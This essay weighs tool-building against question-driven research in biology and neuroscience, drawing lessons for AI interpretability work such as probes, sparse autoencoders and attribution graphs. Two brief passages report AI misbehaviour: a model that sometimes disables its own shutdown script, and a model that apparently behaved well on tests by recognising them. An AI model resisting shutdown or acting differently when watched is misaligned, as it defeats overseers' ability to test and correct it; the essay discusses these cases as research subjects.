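# Tool-first and question-first research in biology and neuroscience, and what they suggest for AI interpretability

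## Tools, questions and interpretability research: the background

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining what happens inside it. Engineers can train a language model without being able to explain in detail how it arrives at its answers. Over the past several years, interpretability researchers have built tools to study this, borrowed many terms from biology, and disagreed about how to spend their time.

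The disagreement is mainly about how to use limited resources. A team of ten researchers with a fixed amount of computing power for the year could build a better tool (an instrument, technique, dataset or software method that many studies can use), hoping to make a whole range of questions easier to answer. Or it could apply existing tools to one question, such as why a certain model sometimes disables the script meant to shut it down, and build something new only if those tools fail. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for the second approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, while Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defended the longer effort to understand networks fully. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) calls for both better methods and more application of existing ones. That is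 probably right for the whole field, but it doesn't settle which of the two a team of ten should work on.

Biologists and neuroscientists faced the same choice between tool-first and question-first research earlier and on a much larger scale, and enough time has passed to examine what their spending produced.

### Ways of starting a project

Tool-first research builds a tool, or collects comprehensive data, before fixing the questions it will answer. Super-resolution microscopy is one example. In the early 2000s, researchers developed several ways to get sharper images from light microscopes. One lights the sample with stripes and infers extra detail from how the stripes interfere with the light coming back. Biologists took years to adopt these methods as routine. Schermelleh, a researcher who works with them, told the magazine Nautilus that many projects now use them for discovery, "not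 just for making nice images."

Question-first research starts from a specific question and uses or builds whatever tool answers it. For example, a public-health team tracing a food poisoning outbreak will interview patients, culture samples and sequence bacterial DNA, and it matters little to the team which method they use to find the source.

Hypothesis-driven research is the stricter form of question-first research. The scientist states a falsifiable claim, derives a prediction from it, and collects data that could refute it. *The hypothesis becomes forced* (Fazio, Khediri and James, 2026) uses the textbook name for this, the hypothetico-deductive method. For example, the claim that penicillin kills bacteria by stopping them from building their cell walls implies that bacteria without walls will survive the drug, and they do.

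Curiosity-driven research studies a phenomenon for its own sake, without a planned application or tool. *The rise of automated curiosity-driven discoveries in chemistry* gives the example of penicillin, whose discovery in 1928 began with a chance observation. Roy, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The PO-Driven Model*, equate the term with basic science and "discovery for discovery's sake", whereas Gigerenzer and colleagues, in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, require only that the scientist, not the funding agency, choose the questions and methods. The second definition would include a scientist who freely decided to build a microscope, so the first is more useful for a comparison with tool-building. In *Everyone knows what science is…until you ask*, an anthropology professor says that curiosity-driven exploration is an ideal of science and not what many practising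 scientists do.

Real projects mix these styles. Elliott, Cheruvelil and colleagues (2016), in *Conceptions of Good Science in Our Data-Rich World*, adopt an account in which research moves back and forth between testing hypotheses, answering questions, exploring, and making tools and methods. Their historical example is Darwin, who spent more than two decades gathering observations, many of them from animal breeders and other amateurs, before he published the *Origin*. He also ran experiments on plants to show that his theory could explain details of their sexual form. MicroRNAs, short molecules that regulate genes, are a more recent example. Biologists treated the first one, found in a worm, as an oddity. *Tiny giants of gene regulation* describes how the field then developed together with the technology for detecting and profiling these molecules. At most points it would be hard to say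 whether the questions were driving the tools or the tools were driving the questions.

Two things complicate sorting old projects into these styles. First, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, deny that anyone explores data without hypotheses. If they are right, "tool-first" is a matter of degree, since someone always has reasons for choosing which organism to sequence. Second, scientists' own labels may mislead. Fazio, Khediri and James interviewed 16 postdoctoral researchers, who broadly regarded hypothesis testing as a mark of good science, though some found it impractical for their own work. Researchers in that position have an incentive to write up a finding as if a hypothesis had come first. The sample is small and comes from chemistry and materials science, but if biologists do this too, a historian who reads only the published papers will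 count too many projects as hypothesis-driven.

### What there is to read inside a network

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a series of layers and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Most language models are transformers, in which attention layers move information between token positions and layers called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) process the information at each position.

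A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are multipliers learned during training, and they stay the same whatever text comes in. Activations are the intermediate values that the model computes for a particular text, and they change with every token. Very loosely, weights correspond to the wiring of a brain and activations to its firing.

Researchers with access to the model can read all of these numbers exactly, but working out what they mean is harder. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore usually look for features instead of interpreting single neurons. A feature is a direction in the network's activity that they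 take to stand for a concept. If the activations at some layer form a vector *x* and the feature is a unit vector *v* in the same space, then *x · v* measures how strongly the concept is present. A space with a thousand dimensions has only a thousand mutually perpendicular directions but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Using these would let a model store many more concepts than it has neurons, with some interference between them.

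A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers think carries out a particular behaviour. Olah and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* that studying the connections between neurons could reveal meaningful algorithms in a network's weights. Even a simple behaviour can involve a large circuit. Gao describes one from 2022 that contains over two dozen attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, and its discoverers did not try to explain the MLP layers.

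### The main tools

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. A researcher might collect a thousand sentences, half of them true and half false, record the activations *x* for each at some layer, and fit a vector *w* and a number *b* so that *w · x + b* is positive for the true sentences and negative for the false ones. If the probe also correctly sorts sentences it wasn't trained on, that layer carries information that separates true from false. This doesn't show that the model uses the information. Probes take very little compute to run, and Google DeepMind's team considers them one of the promising ways to monitor for misuse.

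Steering vectors use the same kind of direction to change behaviour. The researcher takes two prompts that differ in one respect, subtracts the activations of one from those of the other to get a vector *v*, and adds a multiple of *v* to the activations while the model processes new text. A negative multiple suppresses the concept. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests, apparently because it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a vector for "this is an evaluation", built from a single pair of prompts, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Google DeepMind's team, which recounts the case, notes that the vector might have carried some misaligned content of its own and so produced the bad behaviour, but doubts that this happened.

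Ablation means removing or silencing a component, usually by setting its activation to zero or to an average value, to see what changes. Neuroscientists call the equivalent a lesion or an inactivation. If a behaviour disappears, the component was necessary for it under those conditions. To test whether a proposed circuit is sufficient, researchers can ablate everything else and check whether the behaviour survives, as Gao and his colleagues do. In patching, the researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies an activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the answer changes to match the first run's. Self-repair can affect both techniques. Other parts of the network compensate for the damage, so an important component can look unimportant.

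A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to split a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Unlike a probe, it doesn't require researchers to name a concept in advance. In the simplest version, the SAE rebuilds each activation vector *x* as a constant plus a weighted sum of directions, *x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …*, where no weight *f* is negative. Training minimises *‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)*. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second pushes most of the weights to zero, and the constant *λ* sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. Researchers then read the texts on which each feature is most active and give it a label, called an annotation. The reconstruction is never exact, and the *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) notes that not all SAE features are interpretable.

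One project that Google DeepMind's team supervised began with a question and ended up testing a tool. The researchers set out to study why models hallucinate and came across SAE features that seemed to be active only when the model knew facts about the person or thing in the text. Steering with those features made the model invent answers or decline to answer easy questions. The supervisors valued the result mainly as evidence about the usefulness of SAEs.

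Attribution graphs trace the steps a model takes from one prompt to one answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied them to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained a relative of the SAE, with 30 million features, to substitute for the model's MLP neurons. For a given prompt, they then drew a graph whose nodes are the active features and whose edges are the causal effects of one feature on another. "Error nodes" represent whatever the substitute fails to capture, and the researchers took the attention patterns from the original model as given. They then pruned the minor nodes and grouped related ones by hand.

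For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph ran from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. It also showed a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. Since the graph describes the substitute model, the researchers tested it on the real one. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

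### Why biology

Lindsey and colleagues chose that study's title deliberately. They argue that a simple training algorithm produces intricate networks much as the simple principles of evolution produce intricate organisms, so researchers face a similar job in both cases. They also argue that new tools often drive progress in biology, and give the microscope as an example. Robert Hooke coined the word "cell" in 1665 after looking at a slice of cork through one, as Science News recounts. In this comparison, features are the cells of a network and attribution graphs are something like a wiring diagram of a brain. Lindsey and colleagues caution against taking the comparison between features and cells too literally, because cells are well defined and features are still a fuzzy notion. Google DeepMind's team calls this line of work "model biology".

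Tools have crossed between the fields as well. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes a type of sparse autoencoder (SAE) that his group and its collaborators built for recordings from living brains, where single neurons also respond to several things at once. They used it to split the responses of dopamine neurons into one part for a stimulus's value and another for its salience. A post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research, suggests using SAEs on AI models of proteins and cells as a "microscope of sorts" to see what those models have learned about biology.

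The comparison with biology matters because it bears on funding. Lindsey and colleagues call interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", and its tools have had only a few years to prove useful. Biology's tool programmes have run for decades, so we can examine what they cost, who used the results and for what. This precedent helps only to the extent that neural networks resemble organisms in the ways that made those tools worth building. Stability is one of those ways. The human genome hardly changes from one generation of scientists to the next, but AI companies replace their models within months.

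These are the cases that come up most often:

- The Human Genome Project, from 1990 to 2003, set out to read the complete human DNA sequence.
- ENCODE, which began in 2003, attaches annotations to that sequence that say what each stretch of it does.
- Connectomics produces connectomes, maps of the neurons in a nervous system, or part of one, and the connections between them.
- The BRAIN Initiative, a United States programme that dates from 2013, funds tools for recording and controlling the activity of neurons.
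- The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland and the European Union's Human Brain Project tried to simulate brain tissue on computers.
- CRISPR edits genes, GFP makes cells glow, PCR copies DNA and optogenetics switches neurons on and off with light; each is a single tool with its own history.

### What each kind of evidence can show

No one has randomly assigned biologists to build tools or pursue questions and then compared the results after thirty years, so the evidence is indirect. It comes in several kinds, and each requires checking what its design can and cannot show.

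Arguments from first principles can show what would have to be true for one policy to beat the other, but not how often each policy succeeds. For example, a good tool may serve hundreds of later studies even if most attempts to build one fail.

Histories of research programmes record what the funding produced and when. They have no comparison case in which the programme never happened, so it is uncertain how much of the result would have come anyway, perhaps later and more cheaply. People who ran or depended on a programme also write much of its history.

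Histories of single tools describe in detail how each tool came about, but historians choose these tools because they succeeded. Suppose that three out of four famous tools came from curiosity-driven research. If such research also made up three quarters of all biology, it would have produced famous tools at the same rate as other research. To compare research styles, somebody would also have to count the projects that produced no successful tool.

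Citation counts mostly measure use. Scientists cite a methods paper whenever they use the method, whereas a great discovery can become textbook knowledge and stop being cited. Prize records show which work committees chose to honour, often decades later. Neither can show what the same money would have achieved elsewhere.

Studies of grant review can show which proposals reviewers favour and which words they use to criticise the others; "descriptive" is a common one. To find out whether the reviewers are right, researchers would also have to follow the rejected proposals and see what became of them.

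Controlled tests of methods come closest to an experiment. The researcher applies the usual analysis to a system people already understand, such as a computer chip, and checks whether it gives the known answer. A failure is stronger evidence than a success, because a method that works on the known system may still fail on a brain or a much larger network.

The most direct evidence on this question comes from interpretability's own results, but the people who report them have usually built the tools they are judging. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their case studies as existence proofs and as a sample undoubtedly biased by the limits of their tools. The Dallas experiment is good evidence that one model takes a two-step route on one prompt. Finding out how often that model does so, and whether other models do it at all, would take a study whose examples were not selected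 because the method worked on them.

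## The arguments for starting with tools and for starting with questions

The physicist Freeman Dyson made the best-known general argument for tools as a criticism of Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn described fields that work for years within a paradigm, a shared set of theories, methods and model solutions, until anomalies build up that it can't absorb and a rival set of ideas eventually replaces it. In *The Evolution of Science*, Dyson complained that Kuhn had generalised from one case, quantum mechanics in the 1920s, and had misled a generation of students into thinking that new concepts drive every revolution.

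Dyson distinguished two kinds of scientific revolution. A concept-driven revolution starts from a contradiction in a field's theory and explains old things in new ways. A tool-driven revolution usually starts when somebody brings in a technique from another field, and it turns up new things that need explaining. Galileo took his lenses from eyeglass technology, and Watson and Crick worked out the structure of DNA with the help of X-ray diffraction, which came from physics. In his 1997 book *Imagined Worlds*, and in a talk that Rickard quotes, Dyson counted six major concept-driven revolutions in five hundred years besides quantum mechanics (Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Einstein and Freud), and about twenty tool-driven ones.

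That count is weak evidence. Dyson declined to list the twenty, so nobody can check them. The version in *The Evolution of Science* omits Maxwell, and in it Dyson also says that he is not a historian. Alexander Krauss has since made more systematic counts. For anyone deciding what to fund, the bigger problem is that Dyson counted only successes. If scientists had tried to build thirty new tools for every new theory they proposed, twenty successes against seven would mean that a new tool was much less likely to succeed than a new theory.

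His examples also fit "build the tool first" less well than the ratio suggests. Several of the tools came to astronomy from other trades. Spectroscopy came from a commercial glassmaker, and photography brought studio portraitists into the observatories. The Schmidt telescope is closer to a true tool-first case. Bernhard Schmidt, an optical technician, built it in 1932, and it gave sharp images over an area of sky a hundred times larger than ordinary telescopes could. But Fritz Zwicky, a physicist in California, already wanted to study supernovae, or exploding stars. Astronomers had identified very few, and Zwicky saw that he would need many and recognised Schmidt's telescope as the way to find them.

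By 2012 Dyson was treating the two kinds of progress as complementary. In *Is Science Mostly Driven by Ideas or by Tools?* (2012), he compared Kuhn with the historian Peter Galison, whose *Image and Logic* (1997) is full of diagrams of instruments and circuits, as Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Microwaves, Magnetism and Machine Grease* notes. Dyson associated the first half of the twentieth century with Kuhn's kind of progress and the second half with Galison's, and pointed out that steam engines came before thermodynamics. "Both pictures are true and neither is complete," he wrote, in a passage that *Kuhn and Galison* (2019) reproduces. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether a particular field is short of ideas or tools at a particular time.

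The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar, in Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology*, suggested that whether to start with tools or questions depends on how complex the subject is. Physicists can sometimes derive what they want from a simple theory. Chemists start from the hydrogen atom and add many approximations, and when Jogalekar wrote, predicting the most stable crystal of a simple molecule was still much harder than growing the crystal by trial and error. He credited most of what chemists know about molecular structure to a handful of experimental methods, and he expected studies of the cell and the brain to follow the same pattern until they were ready for a unifying theory. Large neural networks seem similar, since nobody can derive their behaviour from first principles.

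However, Dyson and Jogalekar were comparing tools with concepts, not tool-first with question-first research. A scientist with a specific question may need a new tool more than a new theory, so evidence that tools matter does not by itself support building them before anyone has a question.

### What Brenner said

The most quoted line on this subject is the molecular biologist Sydney Brenner's remark that scientific progress "depends on new techniques, new discoveries and new ideas, probably in that order". In *Life sentences* (2002), Brenner recounts how he traced it to his notes for a talk in Basel on 20 March 1980, in which he looked back on a decade of biology. He had written that progress depended on "the interplay of techniques, discoveries and new ideas", which he ranked "probably in that order of decreasing importance". *Nature*'s report of the meeting, on 5 June, left out "interplay"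 and "decreasing importance", and a dictionary of quotations misdated the report to 5 May.

Brenner's original statement is a little different from the slogan. He was talking about "our subject", not all of science. He ranked the three by importance, whereas a reader of the short version could think that techniques come first in time. He also said that the three work together.

In the same talk he worried that the new techniques let scientists get many answers simply by extracting them, and that young biologists felt money and logistics counted for more than ingenuity. In 2002 he made a sarcastic remark about large-scale genome sequencing, and Robert Weinberg made a similar complaint against Todd Golub in 2010. *In the Words of Sydney Brenner* (2008) includes another of his remarks, that the "orgy of fact extraction" had created "a debt of theory". Brenner's views support the value of techniques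 more than they support collecting data without a question.

### Bickle's tool-centred account of neuroscience

The philosopher John Bickle takes a stronger position than Dyson or Brenner. In *Revolutions in Neuroscience*, Bickle (2016) argues that revolutions in neuroscience over the past sixty years have depended "exclusively" on new experimental tools. The four he names are electrodes that record from single neurons in living animals, genetically engineered mice, brain imaging, and light that switches chosen neurons on or off.

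In Bickle's account of the mice, many neuroscientists suspected by the late 1980s that animals learn through long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting increase in the strength of connections between neurons. A drug called AP5 blocks a receptor that LTP depends on. Richard Morris gave it to rats and trained them to find a platform hidden under cloudy water. They did badly, but they managed when a visible marker showed where the platform was, so they could evidently still see and swim well enough. However, AP5 might also have disturbed the hippocampus, a region rats need for this kind of learning, in some way unrelated to LTP. Neuroscientists needed a way to block LTP without affecting anything else. Bickle calls a difficulty like this a tool's "motivating problem".

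Mario Capecchi had developed a way to disable a chosen gene in mice and used it to study development. Alcino Silva, working in Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory, used the technique to remove a single protein that researchers had linked to LTP. In 1992 he and his colleagues reported that the mice had normal synaptic currents but deficient LTP, and never found the hidden platform as quickly as their littermates. Bickle calls the first striking results from a new tool "hook experiments", because they win over other scientists. Gene targeting soon became standard across neurobiology, and later versions could confine the change to one brain region or one period of an animal's life.

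The tool clearly mattered a great deal, but the question came first. Neuroscientists had a hypothesis, knew why the existing drug couldn't test it, and borrowed a technique that could. Bickle also chose his four revolutions himself, and all four involve tools that succeeded, so his argument has the same problem as Dyson's count.

Parker (2018), in *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience*, replied that tools had played only a minor role. One of his best examples is the Golgi stain, which made the fine structure of nerve tissue visible. Camillo Golgi used it to argue that the nervous system is one continuous net, while Santiago Ramón y Cajal used it to argue for separate cells. Parker thinks Cajal got further because he had the idea of looking at simple and embryonic tissue, where the anatomy is easier to follow. Another example is Hermann von Helmholtz, who first measured the speed of nerve signals.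 He used new equipment, but he blamed the long delay in measuring the speed on everyone's assumption that it was infinite.

Parker is also sceptical about the last of Bickle's four tools, optogenetics. Press releases announced that it had revealed the brain's drinking circuit, but scientists had linked the same region to drinking since at least 1970. The new experiments identified which cells there promote drinking and which suppress it. Ed Boyden, who helped to develop optogenetics, wrote that "no major paradigm shift in neuroscience has resulted from the use of optogenetic tools".

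Part of this dispute is about the word "revolution". Parker follows Kuhn, who used it to mean replacing one set of concepts with an incompatible one, and hardly any instrument could do that alone. Bickle uses it to mean a change in which experiments most laboratories can do, so both can be right about optogenetics. The disagreement that matters for funding is whether neuroscientists are now held back more by what they can measure or by the questions they think to ask.

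### Why data about neurons may not explain behaviour

Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), think the problem is what neuroscientists ask. They borrow a framework from David Marr, who studied vision and distinguished three levels at which one can understand a complex system:

- Computation is the problem that the system solves, and why. A bird needs to fly.
- Algorithm is the procedure that solves the problem. The bird flaps its wings.
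- Implementation is the physical machinery that carries out the procedure, which in a bird includes its feathers.

Marr wrote that trying to understand perception through neurons is "like trying to understand a bird's flight by studying only feathers". Bats fly without feathers, birds can fly without flapping, and someone who had seen only a loose ostrich feather would be unlikely to think of flight. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that scientists should first study what an animal is doing and why, then work out what procedures it might be using, and only then look for the neurons responsible. What scientists learn about the neurons can then lead them to revise the procedure.

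Lindsey and colleagues gave a language model a prompt that mentions Dallas. For this prompt, the computation is to name the right city, one algorithm is to find the state and then its capital, and the implementation is what the weights and activations do.

Krakauer and colleagues also compare behaviour to software and neurons to hardware, and doubt that anyone can infer the program by examining the processor, for two main reasons. Different circuits can produce the same behaviour, and one circuit can take part in several behaviours, so a complete description of the circuit isn't enough to identify a single program. Brain tissue can also probably produce many patterns of activity that an animal never uses in its natural life, so a researcher can't tell from recordings alone which patterns matter. They point out that biologists still can't fully explain the behaviour of the roundworm *C. elegans*,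 though they have its genome, cell types and connectome. They also cite an experiment in which standard neuroscience methods failed to recover the known design of a computer chip.

Mirror neurons are their example of what goes wrong. These cells fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual perform it. Many researchers concluded that the monkey understands the other's intention, but they had no separate behavioural test showing that it understood anything. On this view, the neural data were fine, but the researchers read a psychological claim into them.

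They also give cases where behaviour came first. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that the brain could use this difference by delaying the signals from each ear by various amounts and passing them to cells that respond only when both signals arrive together. The cell that responds would then indicate the sound's direction. Researchers knew what to look for from his proposal, and later experiments largely confirmed it in barn owls. Another case is the slow movement of people with Parkinson's disease, which results from a loss of dopamine. Krakauer's group asked patients to reach for things at various speeds and found that they could move as fast as healthy people but were unconsciously reluctant to. This suggested that dopamine plays a role in the motivation to move, and later experiments in mice supported the idea.

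The paper's strongest criticism is that researchers let the available techniques determine their questions. Krakauer and colleagues call this a form of substitution bias, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for answering an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. Asif Ghazanfar, a co-author, told The Atlantic that people often look at new technology and ask, "What questions can I ask with that?" He uses the new tools himself, but he first spent seven years studying how marmoset monkeys call to each other.

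The paper's cases are also hand-picked, and it doesn't count the behavioural theories that led nowhere. Gerbils locate sounds with a different procedure from owls, which counts against the paper's argument. It is hard to see how behaviour alone could have revealed that difference, and someone who trusted the behavioural theory might never have looked for it. So the paper makes a good case that behavioural work should guide neural work, but a weaker case that it must always come first.

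### Replies from the defenders of circuit tools

Rafael Yuste, who develops tools for recording from many neurons at once, told The Atlantic that the criticism misses the point. He said neuroscientists understand something about single neurons and about behaviour, but are ignorant about the circuits in between because they have lacked the means to record from them. He compared studying single neurons to watching television by examining one pixel at a time. By this argument, new tools would broaden the narrow view that Krakauer objects to.

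Krakauer answered that Yuste had only replaced "neuron" with "neural circuit", and that recording more neurons wouldn't automatically lead to understanding. That seems right, but Yuste needs only the weaker claim that some patterns can't be seen until someone can record them, just as a viewer who can see only one pixel of a television screen won't learn much about the programme, whatever theory they start with.

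Boyden responded to the criticism by suggesting new tools that would help researchers deal with the complexity of behaviour. Anne Churchland, who studies decision-making, agreed that her colleagues often treat behaviour as an afterthought, but said that it is hard to get animals to act naturally in a laboratory. If so, a behaviour-first programme may need tools too.

Other neuroscientists think the tools have worked. Wiegert, Spehr and Hanganu-Opatz (2023), in *Systems neuroscience*, credit new technology with greatly advancing the understanding of brain function over two decades, and say that technical limits still get in the way of monitoring brain activity. *Grand Challenge at the Frontiers of Synaptic Neuroscience* refers to a "broad consensus" that new technologies typically drive major advances, which is hard to reconcile with the replies Parker collected. The same article asks how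 scientists could read out every synaptic weight in living brain tissue. Interpretability researchers can already read every weight in a model. Because they have this access, Yuste's reply is much weaker for them, but Krakauer's objection still applies.

### A break-even calculation

A simple model makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and no study has measured them. Suppose a team spends *C* weeks building a tool. Let *p* be the chance that the tool measures what the questions need, *n* the number of questions it serves before it is obsolete, and *s* the weeks it saves on each. If the tool works, it saves *n × s* weeks, so the expected saving is *p × n × s*. The tool pays when

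*p × n × s > C*.

With *p* = 0.5, *s* = 5 and *C* = 100, the tool saves an average of 2.5 weeks per question, so it breaks even after 40 questions. If *p* is only 0.1, it breaks even after 200.

The sooner a tool becomes obsolete, the fewer questions it is used on, so *n* is smaller. Suppose researchers in a field have 20 suitable questions a year for this tool. If the tool lasts two years, it saves just as much time as was spent on it. If new AI models make it useless after six months, it will have been used on 10 questions, and would have had to save 20 weeks on each to make up for that time.

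Whether a tool is worth building also depends on whose questions are counted. A team that asks eight questions a year would take five years to recover the cost of the tool on its own, but five such teams sharing it would take one year. A funder can therefore have good reason to pay for a tool that no single laboratory should build for itself.

Following Krakauer's advice can raise *p*. Suppose the team first spends 20 weeks on one specific question, learns what the tool has to measure, and redesigns it so that *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The work now takes 120 weeks in total, but the break-even point falls to 30 questions. If those 20 weeks only raise *p* to 0.55, the team would need about 44 questions to break even and should have started building straight away.

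The model's largest omission is questions that nobody can answer without the tool, since there is no slower method to compare it with and so no "weeks saved" to count. No drug then available could have answered the question Silva's mice were made to answer, and before Schmidt's telescope Zwicky had no practical way to find supernovae in quantity. We could add a term, *p × m × v*, where *m* is the number of newly possible questions and *v* is the number of weeks of work the team would give up for each answer. At *p* = 0.5 and *v* = 20, ten such questions cover the whole 100 weeks. This is the best argument for tool-first research, but also the easiest to abuse, because the people who want to build the tool usually estimate *v*.

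The model also leaves out the harm a failed tool can do. A tool that seems to work but misleads people wastes more than the weeks spent on it, because others build on the wrong answers. The model also doesn't account for whether the *n* questions were worth answering. If Krakauer and colleagues are right about substitution, a convenient tool can raise *n* by drawing people away from harder questions, which would count as a success in the model.

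## The Human Genome Project and discovery science

Histories of large programmes use real numbers instead of invented ones, but they still lack a comparison case in which the money was spent on something else. Historians also tend to choose famous programmes, so a funder who studies only those will rarely come across failures such as Mohole, a costly plan to drill deep into the earth. One opponent of the Human Genome Project compared it to Mohole, which had already collapsed.

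*Notes from a Revolution*, a history written for Issues in Science and Technology long after the genome project had succeeded, describes the critics' objections as reasonable-sounding at the time but "seriously misguided" in retrospect. Some of them were misguided, but several critics' objections concerned what the same money would have bought elsewhere, and the finished sequence is not evidence against those.

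### The objections of 1990

On 26 February 1990 Martin Rechsteiner, a biochemist at the University of Utah, wrote to the acting director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Rechsteiner (1990) called the Human Genome Project "mediocre science and terrible science policy". He also urged researchers across the country to protest. *Letters Opposing the Human Genome Project*, a tally kept by the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), lists 55 letters.

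Much of his case was about money. The plan was to spend $200 million a year for 15 years, or $3 billion in total, and he doubted that the project would finish on time. Each year's $200 million could instead pay for 1,000 ordinary grants to individual laboratories. He also thought the money would buy very little, because about 95% of human DNA doesn't code for proteins. Janet Stavnezer, another of the letter-writers in NHGRI's archive, called that part "junk as far as we can tell".

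Rechsteiner's best argument was that researchers had recently found the genes behind cystic fibrosis and muscular dystrophy using a rough map of where genes lie, without a detailed sequence. He supported improving the map and using it to study particular diseases, which would have been a question-first programme. Two years later, Lewis Kunkel, a Harvard geneticist whose laboratory had cloned the gene for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, similarly objected in The Harvard Crimson's *Mapping the Human Genome* that the project was taking funds away from research on diseases.

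Others worried about how the project would train young scientists. Beckingham, a biochemist at Rice University, predicted that they would emerge as "the worst kind of mindless technician".

Bernard Davis, a Harvard microbiologist, testified against the project with Rechsteiner at a Senate hearing that July. He thought individual researchers would map and sequence the genome anyway, working as they always had. In the same month, he and Harvard colleagues argued in *The Human Genome and Other Initiatives* (*Science*, 1990) that the programme would best reach its goals if related programmes competed less for funds.

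### Watson's and Gilbert's replies

James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, had said that $200 million was "not all that much money". Rechsteiner replied that it might look like all the money in the world to an assistant professor facing a tenure decision. Both had a point, since the sum was about 3% of what the US government spent on biological research but equal to the budgets of a thousand laboratories.

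The more interesting reply came from Walter Gilbert, a Harvard biologist who had shared a Nobel Prize for a way of sequencing DNA. In *Towards a Paradigm Shift in Biology*, Gilbert (1991) wrote that biologists at the time identified a gene by experiment, cloned it, sequenced it, made its protein and tried to find out what it did. Once every gene was in a database, he argued, a biologist would start from a theoretical conjecture and do experiments only to follow it up or test it. So on his account the largest tool-first project in biology would make ordinary biology more hypothesis-driven, and small laboratories would still do the work.

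He compared sequencing to restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at particular places. In 1970 each of his graduate students had to make their own enzymes. By 1976 his students bought them, and by 1991 none of his students knew how to make one. He expected biologists to be buying their sequences within five years.

Gilbert also suggested that many critics feared "technological unemployment" because their doctorates had trained them in one technique. That may have been true of some, but it doesn't address Rechsteiner's point about the thousand grants. Gilbert's forecasts were better. He expected the whole human sequence by the end of the decade, and scientists announced a draft in June 2000.

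### A plan that began with maps

The project that the critics attacked was more cautious than "sequence everything" suggests. Its blueprint, the National Research Council's *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988), recommended against sequencing the genome straight away because the existing technology was too slow and expensive.

The committee put maps first. A linkage map shows how often people inherit two traits together, which indicates how close the genes are. A physical map comes from chemical measurements on the DNA itself. One form is an ordered collection of DNA fragments that covers a chromosome. At the time, each laboratory looking for a gene had to find its own fragments. The committee argued that a shared collection would quickly pay for itself by ending this duplication. This is the break-even argument for a tool, applied where many laboratories were already doing the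 same work by hand.

Meanwhile, pilot projects would sequence stretches of about a million letters, five to ten times longer than anyone had managed. Each part of the programme should have the potential to make mapping, sequencing or analysis five to ten times more efficient or larger in scale. Going from one million letters to the genome's three billion would take four or five increases of that size. Large-scale sequencing should begin only when the technology and the quality checks were ready.

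The committee also wanted the genomes of the mouse and of simpler organisms, such as bacteria, yeast, a fruit fly and a worm. Evolution tends to preserve the stretches of DNA that matter, so comparing the mouse and human genomes helps to separate those stretches from the rest. Researchers can also find the counterpart of a human gene in yeast or a worm, where it is easier to work out what the gene does. Rechsteiner, however, thought the inclusion of other organisms was a political move, like a defence contractor spreading its factories over several states.

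This design answered the objection that the technology didn't exist and partly answered the one about junk DNA. It did much less to answer the objection about lost grants, because the committee asked for new money on top of existing research budgets but couldn't make Congress provide it.

### What the project delivered, and when

The project officially began in October 1990. The public consortium and Celera, a private company, announced their drafts together in June 2000. The consortium finished a highly accurate version in 2003, two years ahead of the 15-year plan.

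Most of the gain in speed came from better machines. In the mid-1980s the biologist David Baltimore estimated that sequencing the genome would take 100 years. Issues in Science and Technology says he would have been about right with 1985 technology, and gives much of the credit for the speedup to automated sequencers from a private firm, Applied Biosystems. Francis Collins, who led the NIH effort, said in a talk reported by Harvard Magazine (2001) that the project at full speed read a thousand letters a second, and that twenty years earlier a thousand letters had been about enough for a PhD. At a thousand letters a second, one pass through the genome takes about five weeks, although an accurate sequence needs several passes.

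Celera is the closest thing to a test of Davis's claim that the sequence would have come anyway. The company reached a draft at the same time as the governments. But its first money came from the Department of Energy, one of the project's two American sponsors, and many scientists with long experience of the public project joined it, so it is poor evidence of what would have happened without the project. It does suggest that by the late 1990s an organised effort no longer had to be public.

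The sequence also corrected estimates of how many genes humans have. Before it, a common guess was about 100,000, but *The human genome at ten*, an April 2010 editorial in Nature, gives 21,000 protein-coding genes.

Reading a genome then became far cheaper. It could cost $100 million in 2001, but by 2016 the price could be as low as $1,000, according to figures that Plutynski, in *The Cancer Genome Atlas Project*, takes from an interview with that project's director. On average, the cost halved about every 11 months. The Human Genome Project was not responsible for all of this fall, because most of it came after 2003 with a new generation of machines. Later programmes, including the cancer project, also pushed costs down.

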